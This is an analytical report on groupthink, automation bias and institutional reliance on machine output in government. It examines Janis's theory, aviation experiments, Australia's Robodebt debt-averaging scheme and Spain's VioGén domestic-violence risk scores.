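# Groupthink and machine-generated analysis in government

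## What groupthink and automation bias are, and how a machine's output becomes routine

Groupthink is a group's drift toward agreement without voicing doubts or examining alternatives. Automation bias is the habit of relying on a machine's output despite available evidence that it is wrong or has missed something. Psychologists developed the idea of groupthink by studying presidents and their advisers, and much of the idea of automation bias by studying how people fly aircraft. Both are now relevant to ordinary government work because officials increasingly begin with machine-generated analysis when making judgments. This analysis includes scores, rankings, summaries, option lists and drafts produced by software.

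Suppose an official in a housing ministry has until four o'clock to advise her minister on empty homes. Overnight, she received a brief written by a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, which is trained on vast amounts of text and produces text in reply to a prompt. The brief has five headings and four options, ranked by cost and speed. She checks the figures, corrects a date, softens a sentence and sends it on. Nothing in it is false, but she has not asked whether cost and speed were the right tests, whether tenants deserved their own heading, or whether there was a fifth option. These are questions of framing, which is the choice of question, categories, interests and options that comes before any conclusion. Six months later, the ministry's template has a box for the model's ranking, and an official who would rather write a brief from scratch has to explain why.

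Psychologists have studied situations much like the official's afternoon in detail. Explaining the six months that follow is harder and also requires some sociology.

### Janis's theory and its critics

According to Yale Alumni Magazine's *A brief history of groupthink*, the psychologist Irving Janis developed the idea of groupthink during a Yale seminar on small groups. He had been reading about the Bay of Pigs, the failed landing of CIA-backed Cuban exiles in April 1961, and could not understand how President Kennedy's advisers had accepted such a bad plan. He suggested that they might have behaved like the ordinary groups he studied, whose members were most eager to agree when solidarity was high.

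In *Groupthink*, Janis used the word for what happens when "concurrence-seeking becomes so dominant in a cohesive in-group" that it overrides realistic appraisal of the alternatives. In his account, members agree because they have absorbed the group's norms and each feels an inner pull towards believing that whatever the leader or the majority proposes is sound, not because they fear the boss. *Groupthink* was an early statement of the theory, which Janis turned into a book in 1972 and revised in 1982.

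*Beyond Fiasco* (Aldag and Fuller, 1993) sets out the 1982 version in full, as a causal chain. At least moderate cohesion is necessary for groupthink but not sufficient. Two further sets of conditions make it likely. The first is faults in the organisation: the group is insulated from outsiders, its leader is partial, it has no norm of methodical procedure, and its members share a background and an ideology. The second is stress, which can come from an outside threat when there is little hope of a better solution than the leader's, or from recent failures, a very hard task or a moral dilemma. These conditions produce a drive for agreement, which produces symptoms that lead to defective decisions. The group considers too few alternatives, searches poorly for information and makes no contingency plan.

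Janis listed eight symptoms of groupthink. Members feel invulnerable and do not question their own morality. They explain away warnings and hold crude stereotypes of their opponents. They press dissenters to conform, censor their own doubts and take silence for consent, so the group looks unanimous when it is not. Some members appoint themselves "mindguards" and keep unwelcome information from the leader.

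Janis drew most of these from the Bay of Pigs. The planners assumed that obsolete bombers could destroy Castro's air force on the ground, that his army was weak and that he could not put down an uprising. All three assumptions were wrong, and Janis found that none of Kennedy's advisers had questioned the CIA about them. Kennedy asked sceptical questions, but he let the CIA's men rebut each doubt as soon as someone voiced it. Arthur Schlesinger, a historian and White House adviser, put strong objections in a memorandum but said almost nothing in the meetings. At the most important meeting, Kennedy went round the table for votes and did not call on him. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, told Schlesinger privately that the president had made up his mind and that everyone should now help.

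A less famous passage in the same essay is closer to the housing brief. In 1966 President Johnson and his advisers chose bombing targets in North Vietnam over Tuesday lunches. They scored each target on four factors, including the danger of heavy civilian casualties, and averaged the scores. Janis suspected that this procedure made them feel morally justified, since the checklist included civilian casualties, but he admitted that the evidence was scant. His suspicion applies well beyond 1966, because a fixed scheme of headings and weights can make people feel they have considered a matter when they have only recorded it.

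*Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) reviewed the historical case studies of groupthink and eleven laboratory studies. Neither gave much support to the role of cohesion, which is central to Janis's account. One experiment found more self-censorship in groups that were not cohesive, and a meta-analysis of nine studies found no overall relation between cohesion and the quality of decisions. The evidence was stronger for organisational faults. In the most rigorous study of the historical record, Tetlock and colleagues compared ten cases and found that the drive for agreement was strongly linked to faults of structure and procedure, but only weakly to cohesion and stressful situations. In the laboratory, groups with a directive leader generally brought up fewer facts and solutions. The jury in the drug trial of the car maker John DeLorean had most of the preconditions for groupthink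 but none of the symptoms, which researchers attributed to its methodical procedure.

Other assessments are much harsher. Aldag (2022), in *Groupthink*, described an experiment by Won-Woo Park that tested 23 of the theory's predictions. Two held, and seven came out significantly in the opposite direction. Rose (2011), in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory*, counted 24 variables in the model and judged that researchers had adequately tested only a few. Even the theory's founding case is less clear than it once seemed. Gleijeses (2009), in *Ships in the Night*, drew on declassified papers and interviews with the protagonists and concluded that poor service from a young White House staff could not by itself explain the decision. The term has stayed popular despite these criticisms. A US presidential commission used it in 2005 to explain why Western intelligence services had agreed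 about Iraqi weapons, and the charge came up again with Britain's Iraq Inquiry.

Aldag also notes that Janis wrote about "hot" decisions, made under severe threat, and did not extend the theory to routine work. A clerk processing benefit claims does not usually face that kind of threat. Janis's full model therefore doesn't fit most government use of machine output, and "groupthink" applies there only in the modest sense of excessive agreement-seeking.

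Two findings about groupthink also apply to machine-generated analysis. The first is that procedure and leadership matter more than warm feeling among members. A ranked list that arrives before anyone has spoken is somewhat like a leader who states a preference at the outset, though this is an analogy, since the experiments used human leaders. The second is that members may agree publicly without being persuaded. McCauley, whose reanalysis Esser reports, distinguished internalisation, where members come to believe the group's view, from compliance, where they go along in public but disagree in private. He found compliance in two of six groupthink decisions, including the Bay of Pigs. An office where staff have stopped doubting the software needs a different remedy from one where they doubt it and sign anyway.

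### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Groupthink needs a group. Automation bias does not, and the clearest demonstration comes from students who sat alone in front of a screen.

*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, distinguished two errors. A commission error is following a machine's wrong advice without checking other information, or despite contrary information. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. To measure these errors, Skitka gave 80 undergraduates a simulated flying task in which they tracked a target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended responses. She told this half that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right.

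Out of 100 events, the aid failed to flag six. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, and students without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions the aid gave a directive that the gauges or the map contradicted, and students followed it 3.92 times on average. Nearly a quarter followed it all six times. The students followed these directives even though they underestimated the aid's reliability, which they put at about 82 per cent when the true figure was 94.

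The same experiment also shows why organisations buy such aids. Over all 100 events, students with the aid got 88.67 right on average, against 83.68 for those without. Relying on a good system usually improves accuracy, and most errors occur in the few cases where the system fails. Evidence that officials rely on software therefore proves little unless it also shows whether their reliance is calibrated, meaning that they follow the machine when it is likely to be right and overrule it when it is likely to be wrong.

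Later work outside aviation supports this, with reservations. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of computer-aided pathology, cites a meta-analysis of clinical decision-support systems. These systems analyse data and suggest conclusions or actions, while a person formally decides. The meta-analysis found that wrong advice raised the likelihood of a wrong clinical judgment by 26 per cent. The study also describes a clean way to measure the effect, which is to count the cases in which someone first judges correctly, then switches after seeing a wrong output. Few government bodies could do this today, because few record an official's judgment before the official sees the machine's output.

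The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. People corrected wrong suggestions less often when a correction took extra effort, and less often when they thought well of AI. Forms that make corrections harder may therefore leave more errors in place.

The main reservation about the evidence for automation bias is that much of it comes from people who were not experts in the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks they had no stake in and knew nothing about, such as guessing whether a stranger would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias used experts on tasks that fitted their work,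 and where experts did show the bias on their real tasks, the evidence was much weaker. Officials are usually more like the experts than the online workers, but short experiments leave out pressures that officials face, such as caseload targets and managers.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, in which people reject a machine's output even though it is better than their own judgment. The name comes from Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, who in 2015 had people choose between a statistical model's forecasts and human ones. People who had seen the model's forecasts, including its mistakes, chose it less often, even when they had seen it beat the human forecaster. A high override rate, the share of cases in which an official changes what the system recommended, therefore doesn't prove healthy scepticism, since staff may be rejecting good advice. *Stuck on Suggestions*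 offers one link between the two errors from older work by Lee and Moray, which is that people side with the machine when they trust it more than they trust themselves. A new official may therefore rely too much on a score that an official with thirty years' experience dismisses too readily.

### One person, a group, an organisation

In the housing ministry, deference can happen at three levels, and the evidence for one does not establish the others.

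The individual official accepts the ranking because it looks right and checking it takes work. This is automation bias in the strict sense, and the experiments above are directly relevant to it.

Six officials meet to discuss the brief. Each has a doubt about the ranking but says nothing, supposing that the model already accounts for it or that the other five are satisfied. Social psychologists called this pluralistic ignorance long before Janis, and it requires no error by the machine, only a shared belief that its output has settled the matter. It is easy to confuse with convergence, in which several people reach similar conclusions because they used the same or similar models, not because they judged independently. Six officials who each consulted the same chatbot may agree sincerely and without pressure, but their agreement is still worth little more than one opinion. Adding people does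 not automatically help either. Skitka later ran her task with crews of two, and she and her colleagues reported in 2000 that the crews were as likely as people working alone to miss events the aid failed to flag and to follow its wrong directives.

The ministry puts the ranking into its template, sets deadlines that assume the model has written the first draft, and files the ranking as the reason for the decision. From then on, the model's output shapes the briefs even if no individual is biased towards it. A sceptical newcomer will produce much the same briefs as a credulous one, because the template, deadlines and records are all built around that output. Institutional internalisation is the point at which an organisation's routines, roles and records treat machine output as the normal basis for judgment. It differs from McCauley's internalisation, which happens in people's heads, so an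 organisation can rely wholly on a system that its own staff distrust.

Two classic works of sociology help to explain how this happens, though both predate the software by decades. In *The Social Construction of Reality* (1966), Peter Berger and Thomas Luckmann argue that people who repeat an action stop deliberating over it, which saves effort. When several people share the habit, they come to expect it of one another and of anyone in the same role. The people who invented the routine remember that they made it up and could do otherwise. Those who come later don't have that memory, so they take the routine as a fact about the place, and someone gives them reasons for it. Applied to the ministry, this suggests that staff turnover matters as much as anyone's psychology. The officials who watched the pilot project know that the ranking was an experiment with known faults, but recruits who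 join two years later see it as a normal part of a brief.

John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organisations often adopt practices their surroundings regard as rational and modern because doing so brings legitimacy and funds, whether or not the work improves. Since these practices may fit the real work badly, organisations keep the two apart and avoid looking closely at results. A ministry might buy an AI system because serious ministries are expected to have one. Human review can be ceremonial in the same way, and it then amounts to rubber-stamping, in which a person formally approves a result without a review that could have changed it.

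Berger and Luckmann's theory predicts that habits deepen with use, whereas Meyer and Rowan's allows adoption to remain ceremonial, with the system appearing in the annual report while staff quietly work as they always did. If officials ignore the output, the body has adopted a symbol without internalising anything. A real case might fit either theory, and purchase records alone are not enough to tell which.

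### Five steps from adoption to dependence

The following account joins these ideas into one sequence. The synthesis is this report's own. None of the sources above proposes it, and nobody has tested it as a whole. Bengio and colleagues consider it still highly speculative that weakened individual judgment might in time undermine institutional accountability, and this account deserves the same caution. It also claims that the steps happen in a particular order. If a body shows the later steps without the earlier ones, each step may be real but the sequence wrong.

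1. A public body adopts the system under pressure of time or money. Bengio and colleagues observe that organisations and governments have incentives to deploy AI quickly, which leaves less room to evaluate its effects. Budget papers that book savings in advance would support this step, as would a trial that managers shortened or skipped. A slow adoption after a fair comparison with existing practice would count against it. The step concerns why organisations buy, and it does not assume that a hurried official defers more than a calm one. On that question the experiments disagree, as *Stuck on Suggestions* notes.

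2. The output becomes the default, and departures from it need reasons. The best evidence is in the design of forms: a field that arrives already filled in, or a rule that demands a written justification for changing a score and none for accepting it. A low override rate fits this step but cannot prove it, since officials also leave a system alone when it is right. More telling is how often they overrule it in cases where it was wrong. If overrides rise where the system performs badly, or if officials must record their own view before they see the output, the default is weaker than the account supposes.

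3. Other sources of judgment shrink, and so do the skills behind them. The experimental support is recent and comes mostly from outside government. Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI had fallen by about 6 per cent three months after AI support arrived. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) points to experiments in which people went on reproducing an AI's biases when they later judged alone. In a public body one would look for abolished specialist posts, lapsed contracts with outside experts, and staff who do worse than before on unaided tests. Steady unaided performance would be strong evidence against. Posts also disappear for reasons that have nothing to do with software, so a bare fall in headcount proves little unless the timing or the documents tie it to the system.

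4. The body redefines the job as processing the output. Here the laboratory offers almost nothing, because a student in an experiment has no job description. The evidence has to come from documents and interviews: targets that count cases cleared, training that covers the screens and leaves out the subject, officials who describe themselves as working "the system" where their predecessors worked a case. It would count against the account if staff still had the time and authority to gather evidence of their own, and used them.

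5. Objecting becomes costly. The cost may be a reprimand, but more often it is duller than that: an extra form, a missed deadline, or personal blame for an override that goes wrong when nobody answers for an acceptance that goes wrong. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested professional pilots in a simulator and found that accountability imposed by the experimenters made no significant difference. Pilots who themselves felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. That second result came from an analysis after the fact, so it may only show that careful pilots feel responsible. It does suggest that a line in a policy making officials "accountable" will not do much alone. Penalties for dissent would support this step, and so would doubts that turn up in private notes and never in the minutes, as Schlesinger's did. Objections that staff raise openly, and that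 change outcomes at no cost to the people who raise them, would count against it. Silence is the hard case, because it fits intimidation, lost skill and honest agreement equally well, and only interviews or a test with planted errors could tell them apart.

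## Robodebt: an Australian department and its automated debt calculations

Robodebt was a data-matching program joined to a fixed arithmetic rule, which the Australian government used between 2015 and 2019 to demand money from people who had received welfare benefits. Although it was not AI, it is one of the best cases for studying how officials come to rely on machine output, because the organisational record is unusually complete. A Royal Commission, the highest form of public inquiry in Australia, heard 115 witnesses and obtained more than 958,000 government documents, according to the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), which reprints the commission's preface and overview. The emails and sworn testimony make it easier than usual to tell whether staff who kept quiet were afraid or agreed.

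The Department of Human Services paid benefits through its Centrelink offices and pursued overpayments, and the Department of Social Services was responsible for the underlying law and policy.

### How averaging produced a debt

Australian law set benefits by the fortnight. A person who earned nothing in a fortnight was entitled to full support for it, whatever they had earned earlier in the year. Employers, however, reported wages to the tax office as a total for a period of employment, which they could give simply as the whole financial year.

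Robodebt first compared the annual income an employer had reported with the income the person had declared to Centrelink. If the two did not match, the person received a letter telling them to go online and explain. If they did not reply, could not supply details that the department would accept, or confirmed that the annual total was right, the system divided that total evenly among the fortnights in the period. It then recalculated each fortnight's benefit as if the person had earned the average, and treated any excess payment as a debt. It could also add a 10 per cent penalty.

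Take someone who earns A$26,000 in the first 13 fortnights of a year, loses the job and spends the other 13 fortnights on benefit with no income. Suppose that the employer has reported the whole year as the period of employment, and that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above A$100. (The real rules were more complicated.)

| | Fortnights 1–13, in work | Fortnights 14–26, on benefit |
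|---|---|---|
| Actual income per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged income per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Correct reduction in benefit | none to reduce | A$0 |
| Reduction after averaging | none to reduce | A$450 |

The A$450 is half of the A$900 by which the averaged income exceeds the threshold. Over the 13 fortnights on benefit, the system therefore calculates a debt of 13 × A$450 = A$5,850, although the person declared everything correctly and owes nothing.

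A second person who earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year, spent the same 13 fortnights on benefit and declared no income would actually owe A$5,850. The two people's tax records are identical, so however carefully the department did the arithmetic, it could only tell this person from the honest claimant by checking payslips or bank records or by calling the employer.

Officials used averaging before Robodebt, but the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) explains that they did so rarely, usually with the recipient's agreement and alongside other evidence that the person's income was regular. They also had good warning of what would happen without that evidence, because in 2014 Human Services compared averaged debts with manually calculated ones and found that just over 95 per cent differed.

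### From proposal to collapse

The compliance branch of Human Services proposed averaging income in 2014, when its staff were under pressure to carry out more reviews. According to a minute written that June, existing law allowed averaging. Later that year, lawyers at Social Services advised that debts calculated this way might not be consistent with the legislation. David Mason, an acting director there, wrote in November that his department would not support the proposal because, under the law, employment income was assessed fortnightly (Macdonald, *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, 2023).

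Social Services repeated its objections in January 2015. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, responded by removing the words "smoothing", "averaging" and "apportioning" from a draft brief to ministers. Scott Morrison, then social services minister, signed a version on 20 February that still recorded that the change would need legislation. The proposal that went to a cabinet committee in March omitted this and any mention of averaging, and stated that nothing would change in how the department assessed income. The government put the measure in its May budget as the main part of a package expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

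Before Robodebt, compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those where an overpayment looked most likely. An officer checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if the mismatch remained, asked the employer for detailed pay information. Tasmanian Times describes how the new scheme reversed this by treating the tax figure as the primary evidence and making recipients disprove it, sometimes for work they had done five years earlier. The department had told people on its website to keep payslips for six months. Its staff also deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

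According to a Senate committee in the Parliament of Australia's *Data matching*, officers stopped checking incomes manually in November 2016. The main change came earlier, since a manual version of the scheme in 2015 already raised debts from tax data when people did not respond. In a pilot of 2,600 recipients that May and June, about 60 per cent never answered. The royal commission later observed, in a passage reproduced in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, that if this happened at full scale, 60 per cent of the planned reviews would produce debts that were probably wrong. Officials drafted a brief on the pilot's results for Kathryn Campbell, the secretary (chief official) of Human Services. A November 2015 email records Withnell's advice that the brief would not go to her.

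In September 2016 the department moved from a trial of about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week, roughly the number of cases its officers had once reviewed in a year. By late January 2017 it had raised debts calculated by averaging against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system. Newspapers reported many demonstrably false debts, and some recipients had first heard of theirs from a debt collector.

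The commission considered that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at this point. Ministers instead defended it and made limited repairs, including a manual step before averaging. A Social Services lawyer produced a new opinion that averaging was acceptable "as a last resort", citing no statute or case. Officials gave this opinion to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who was investigating the scheme, and at first withheld the contrary advice of 2014. In his 2017 report, the Ombudsman described how the system would fill gaps in a person's record with averaged income, but he concluded that the debts were accurate on the available information. Ministers and officials cited him for the next two years as proof that the scheme was lawful.

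The departments continued to receive legal warnings about averaging. On 8 March 2017 a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, found that averaging was unlawful because it was not sufficient evidence of a debt. Human Services did not appeal, but it continued averaging in other cases. The tribunal did not publish its first-tier decisions, which made them easier to ignore. In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz gave Social Services a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible. The department paid for the draft but never had it finalised.

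Two people forced a change by challenging their debts in the Federal Court in 2019. In September, the Solicitor-General, a senior legal adviser to the government, advised that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence. Human Services, by then renamed Services Australia, took six weeks to pass this advice on to Social Services, according to Lawyers Weekly's *Compromised in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report*. On 19 November 2019, the responsible minister announced that the government would stop raising debts based solely on averaged income. The scheme closed in June 2020.

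### What staff reported, and to whom

Early in 2016, Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer at Human Services, told her supervisor and an internal help desk that the process did not collect the information needed to investigate a mismatch properly. She then took the matter to her assistant director and director. In one message, quoted by Macdonald, she wrote, "we are being asked to ignore evidence that no debt exists". She went on to call this a request to commit fraud.

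On 25 January 2017 Campbell emailed all staff, assuring them that the department had not changed how it assessed income or calculated debts. Taylor knew from her own work that this was false. The Canberra Times reports that she replied directly, describing herself as a loyal employee who had only ever raised concerns in-house, and told Campbell that someone was misleading her. The Royal Commission found that Campbell failed to engage with Taylor's reply. Taylor retired in mid-2017.

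The commission's findings suggest that the facts had reached the top, contrary to Taylor's assumption. The commission concluded that Campbell knew in 2015 that the cabinet proposal was misleading about averaging but stayed silent, because Morrison wanted the measure and the promised savings were impossible without averaging. It also found that in January 2017 she told officials to stop working on a request for legal advice about averaging.

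That month, another Centrelink worker told a journalist that the system counted some income twice and included income it should have left out, and that instructions stopped officers from checking its results against evidence already on file. Alan Tudge, the human services minister, dictated comments for the journalist less than 15 minutes after hearing of the allegations, and his comments did not address incorrect debts. The department publicly dismissed the claims as incorrect while introducing its own manual check. According to Self Employed Australia's extracts, briefings to the minister during 2016 had reported record numbers of reviews and left out staff concerns and system faults.

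Objections from policy staff also had little effect. Kristin Lumley, an assistant director at Social Services, had doubted the scheme's legality since early 2017. Her superiors refused her first request for outside legal advice. A later manager agreed, which led to the Clayton Utz draft. Lumley then assembled a folder of all the legal opinions and kept asking what would happen to the draft. The commission found that her manager had done nothing to bring it to the minister or the secretary.

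Robodebt involved little of the silent agreement that Janis described. People objected repeatedly, in writing and to the right superiors, and some of them were experts in the relevant law. Many others kept quiet, or spoke only afterwards. Riotact (2023) published accounts that staff had sent to the commission, some time after the events, while still fearing repercussions if they were named. One former employee wrote that colleagues at a service centre had thought averaging illegal and unfair from the first day. The employee was recalling this after the scheme had been discredited, so the account is weaker evidence than Taylor's emails, but it is consistent with them.

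### The findings on leaders

After the Royal Commission reported in July 2023, a taskforce supported 16 inquiries into individual officials. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Centralised Code of Conduct Inquiry Taskforce* (2024) reports that 12 people had breached the public service's code of conduct a total of 97 times. The commissioner chose to name only two of them, both former secretaries. Campbell had committed 12 of the breaches and her successor, Renée Leon, 13.

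The count is a poor guide to blame. Leon took over in September 2017 and, unlike Campbell, had no part in designing the scheme. She asked her chief counsel more than once whether it was lawful, and the counsel assured her that it was. But in March 2019 she told the Ombudsman, without a proper basis, that the legal position was not uncertain, and persuaded him to drop a passage on legality from his next report.

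The findings against Campbell included failing to ensure that officials sought legal advice and creating a culture that prevented people from raising problems properly. *Human services officials breached code of conduct over robodebt, taskforce finds*, published by SBS, reports that the taskforce described senior leaders as intimidating. The taskforce found that employees felt unable to raise risks and that managers often saw criticism as an obstacle to carrying out government policy. The culture punished criticism in this sense, though the findings do not list formal penalties against particular critics. Four officials still in the public service received sanctions such as fines, demotions and reprimands.

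The taskforce's summary adds that these were experienced people with excellent reputations. The Australian Public Service Commission concluded that many of them had focused on a single objective, savings, and that almost all failed to challenge the status quo as concerns emerged.

### Savings or belief in the machine?

One objection to treating Robodebt as a story about machine output is that nobody in charge needed to believe the output. On this view, ministers wanted savings, officials wanted to please ministers, and the software was the means. Shah, in *Australia's Robodebt scheme*, blames a political culture that made scapegoats of welfare recipients. In its preface, the Royal Commission also points to politics, remarking on how far public servants would go "to oblige ministers on a quest for savings".

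The documents mostly support this explanation. Officials removed the calculation's name from a brief to ministers, halted a request for legal advice and withheld an old opinion from the Ombudsman. People who trusted the calculation would have had no reason to do these things. In 2017 the consulting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers had nearly finished a critical report on the scheme when, the commission found, Campbell decided that the firm should not deliver it. The wave of false debts at the start of 2017 should also have shaken senior officials if they had honestly believed in averaging, yet the scheme ran for nearly three more years.

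Some officials do seem to have believed in it. Scott Britton and Jason Ryman, who helped write the proposal, testified that they saw no conflict with the law in 2014 because the department had always used averaging to calculate debts. The commission found no evidence that they knew then that the planned use was unlawful. But their confidence rested on office custom and predated the online system. Later, people relied on one another's assurances. Leon relied on her counsel, the Ombudsman on a letter from the head of Social Services, and Michael Keenan, who became human services minister in December 2017, on the Ombudsman. Neither reliance on custom nor reliance on other people's assurances is automation bias as Skitka measured it.

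Political pressure only partly explains Robodebt. Governments had wanted welfare savings before, and compliance officers had still checked each case. The budget figure depended on processing several hundred thousand mismatches with almost no staff time, which only an automated process could do. Automation also made it harder for officials to act on their doubts. Officers had previously needed to gather evidence before raising a debt, so one who was unsure could keep asking. Robodebt raised the debt unless somebody intervened, and the instructions discouraged intervention. Leaders adopted the scheme and kept it going because of the pressure for savings, but its design allowed the department to raise so many false debts even while it employed people who knew they were false.

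### Repayment, investigations and what agencies told their staff

The original package was supposed to save A$1.7 billion, but in 2020 the government agreed to refund A$746 million to some 381,000 people and to write off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. A class action by recipients also led to about A$112 million in settlement payments in 2022. The recipients' lawyers appealed against that settlement in September 2024, and the two sides then agreed a larger one. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the Federal Court approved it on 23 June 2026. The government will pay a further A$475 million in compensation, plus A$13.5 million in legal costs and up to A$60 million for administration. Lawyers expect to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, while people who chose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028. The New Daily's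 *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) counts about 125,000 registered claimants and puts the government's total cost above A$2.4 billion.

The Royal Commission referred five officials and Morrison to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), according to Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*. In June 2024, the NACC announced that it would not investigate them because it was unlikely to find significant new evidence, as The New Daily reported in *Anti-corruption watchdog won't pursue robodebt referrals* (2024). However, it opened an investigation in April 2025.

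The National Anti-Corruption Commission published the results of its investigation, *Operation Myrtleford*, on 11 March 2026. It found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Withnell had intentionally misled Social Services officers in 2015, and Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The Commission cleared the other four, including Morrison. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution because key admissions were inadmissible in a criminal court and the remaining evidence was not strong enough. The findings matter to the question of belief because deliberate deception is a different failing from excessive trust.

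It is harder to establish whether the rest of the public service learned anything. Daniel Casey and Maria Maley of the Australian National University used freedom of information law to obtain what the heads of all 113 federal agencies told their staff about Robodebt in the six months after the Royal Commission reported. According to ANU's *Making sense of Robodebt's failures is key to cultural reform*, 50 agencies told their staff nothing. These agencies, which included the departments of Defence and Home Affairs, employed more than 45,000 people, over a quarter of the service. Of the 16 full departments, 13 did communicate with staff, but only four addressed the problem of excessive responsiveness to ministers. Services Australia was one of the better performers and held open discussions with its staff.

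The study measured what leaders communicated, not what employees learned. Robodebt was front-page news, so employees didn't need an email from the secretary to hear of it. Leaders' silence still matters because of the newcomers in Berger and Luckmann's account. Unless someone explains to them how ordinary officials came to run the scheme, they may think it was the work of a few bad people in another department.

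### How far the five steps fit

The first two of the five steps from adoption to dependence are clear in the record. The government booked the savings in advance and expanded the scheme without properly evaluating the pilot, and the averaged figure stood unless the recipient could disprove it. There is also fairly strong evidence for the fourth step, in which the job becomes processing the output. Managers told compliance officers to send people back to the online system, and senior staff measured success by reviews completed and money saved.

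The third step fits only in part. Checks with employers largely disappeared, but this was because the department designed the scheme without them, not because staff grew used to the software. Officers such as Taylor kept the skill to see what was wrong. The fifth step, in which objecting becomes difficult, is well documented but came too early to fit the sequence. The Royal Commission described intense pressure and unheard concerns in 2014, before there was a system to defend. The difficulty of objecting was therefore as much a cause of the dependence as a result of it. The department came to rely wholly on a calculation that many of its own staff distrusted, which is institutional internalisation without much personal belief.

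## Risk scores in Spanish policing: how often officials overrule the system

Spanish police use VioGén to estimate the risk that a man who has attacked or threatened his partner or former partner will do so again. Unlike in Robodebt, an officer sees every result and may raise the score but not lower it. According to a widely repeated figure, officers keep the automatic score in about 95 per cent of cases. The figure suggests rubber-stamping but doesn't prove it, because it doesn't show how often the score was wrong or whether officers changed the right ones.

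### From questionnaire to protection

The interior ministry launched VioGén in July 2007, three years after Spain passed a law on gender violence. Police use it everywhere except Catalonia and the Basque Country, which have their own tools. By January 2025, police had carried out more than 7.1 million assessments, according to the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), which sets the current rules.

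When a woman reports violence, an officer fills in a form about her case. The version introduced in March 2019 had 35 indicators, covering the history of violence, the man, the woman's vulnerability, any children and aggravating circumstances. The officer marked each indicator as present or absent, and the software added up the weights of those present. The ministry keeps the current weights secret, but an external audit by Eticas, a Spanish organisation that examines algorithms, reproduces the cut-offs for the previous version (*Auditoría Externa de VioGén*, 2022). A total of up to 9.353 meant "no apreciado" (no risk detected) and anything above 45.284 meant extreme risk, with low, medium and high risk in between.

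The developers chose these cut-offs so that few dangerous cases would fall below the first threshold, most serious cases would land above medium, and the number of cases at each level would suit the resources available for protection. The last aim affects how cases are framed for officers. A "medium" score partly reflects how many women the police have the resources to protect, and an officer reviewing a single case cannot change the cut-offs.

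The risk level determines what the police must do. Each level adds measures to those required at the level below, and the main measures under the 2025 rules are as follows.

| Level | Main police measures | Next review if nothing happens |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Round-the-clock contact numbers, safety advice, contact by telephone or in person | 60 days with court measures in force, 90 without |
| Medium | Personal interview, occasional surveillance at home, work and the children's school, escort to court if needed | 30 days |
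| High | Frequent random checks on the man's movements, request to prosecutors for an electronic tag | 7 days |
| Extreme | Permanent protection in person, intensive control of the man's movements | 72 hours |

Officers may raise the level if they see signs of danger that the form's indicators do not cover. They may not lower it.

### Where the 95 per cent comes from

Eticas took the 95 per cent figure in its audit from a 2014 work by Jorge Zurita Bayona rather than measuring it. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*, written two years before the audit, had already traced the figure to a 2014 study. The interior ministry's own book on the system, *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja*, lists Zurita Bayona as a collaborator. He may well have had good data, but Eticas could not check it because the ministry refused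 it access to the original dataset.

The figure has become less precise as people repeated it. In one passage the audit changes 95 per cent of cases to 95 per cent of officers, which is a different claim. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, a summary web page, presents the figure as the audit's own finding. It also says that 35 per cent of the women interviewed knew their score, whereas the audit found that 35 per cent had not been told it. The Markup's *Police Are Looking to Algorithms to Predict Domestic Violence* (2022) credited the 95 per cent to Eticas but warned that the audit relied on limited data. These reports all repeat a single measurement without independently confirming it.

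The 5 per cent figure is also old. The ministry has changed the form and the rules several times since 2014. In 2019 it added a second calculation, the H-scale, which checks for signs of lethal violence and can raise the risk level automatically. Officers may therefore no longer need to raise some cases by hand. The override rate today could be higher or lower.

Even an up-to-date override rate would miss much of what officers contribute. *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España* (Martínez Garay, 2025) describes an independent assessment that Martínez Garay led at the University of Valencia. The team interviewed two policewomen with experience of these cases, and both said that nearly every item on the form requires a judgment before the officer can mark it. For example, an officer has to decide whether a man's jealousy is exaggerated, or whether sex was forced when the woman gave in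 because an earlier refusal had led to a torrent of insults. Officers therefore influence the score before they see it. An officer who believes a woman is in danger may mark doubtful items as present and then have no need to override the score.

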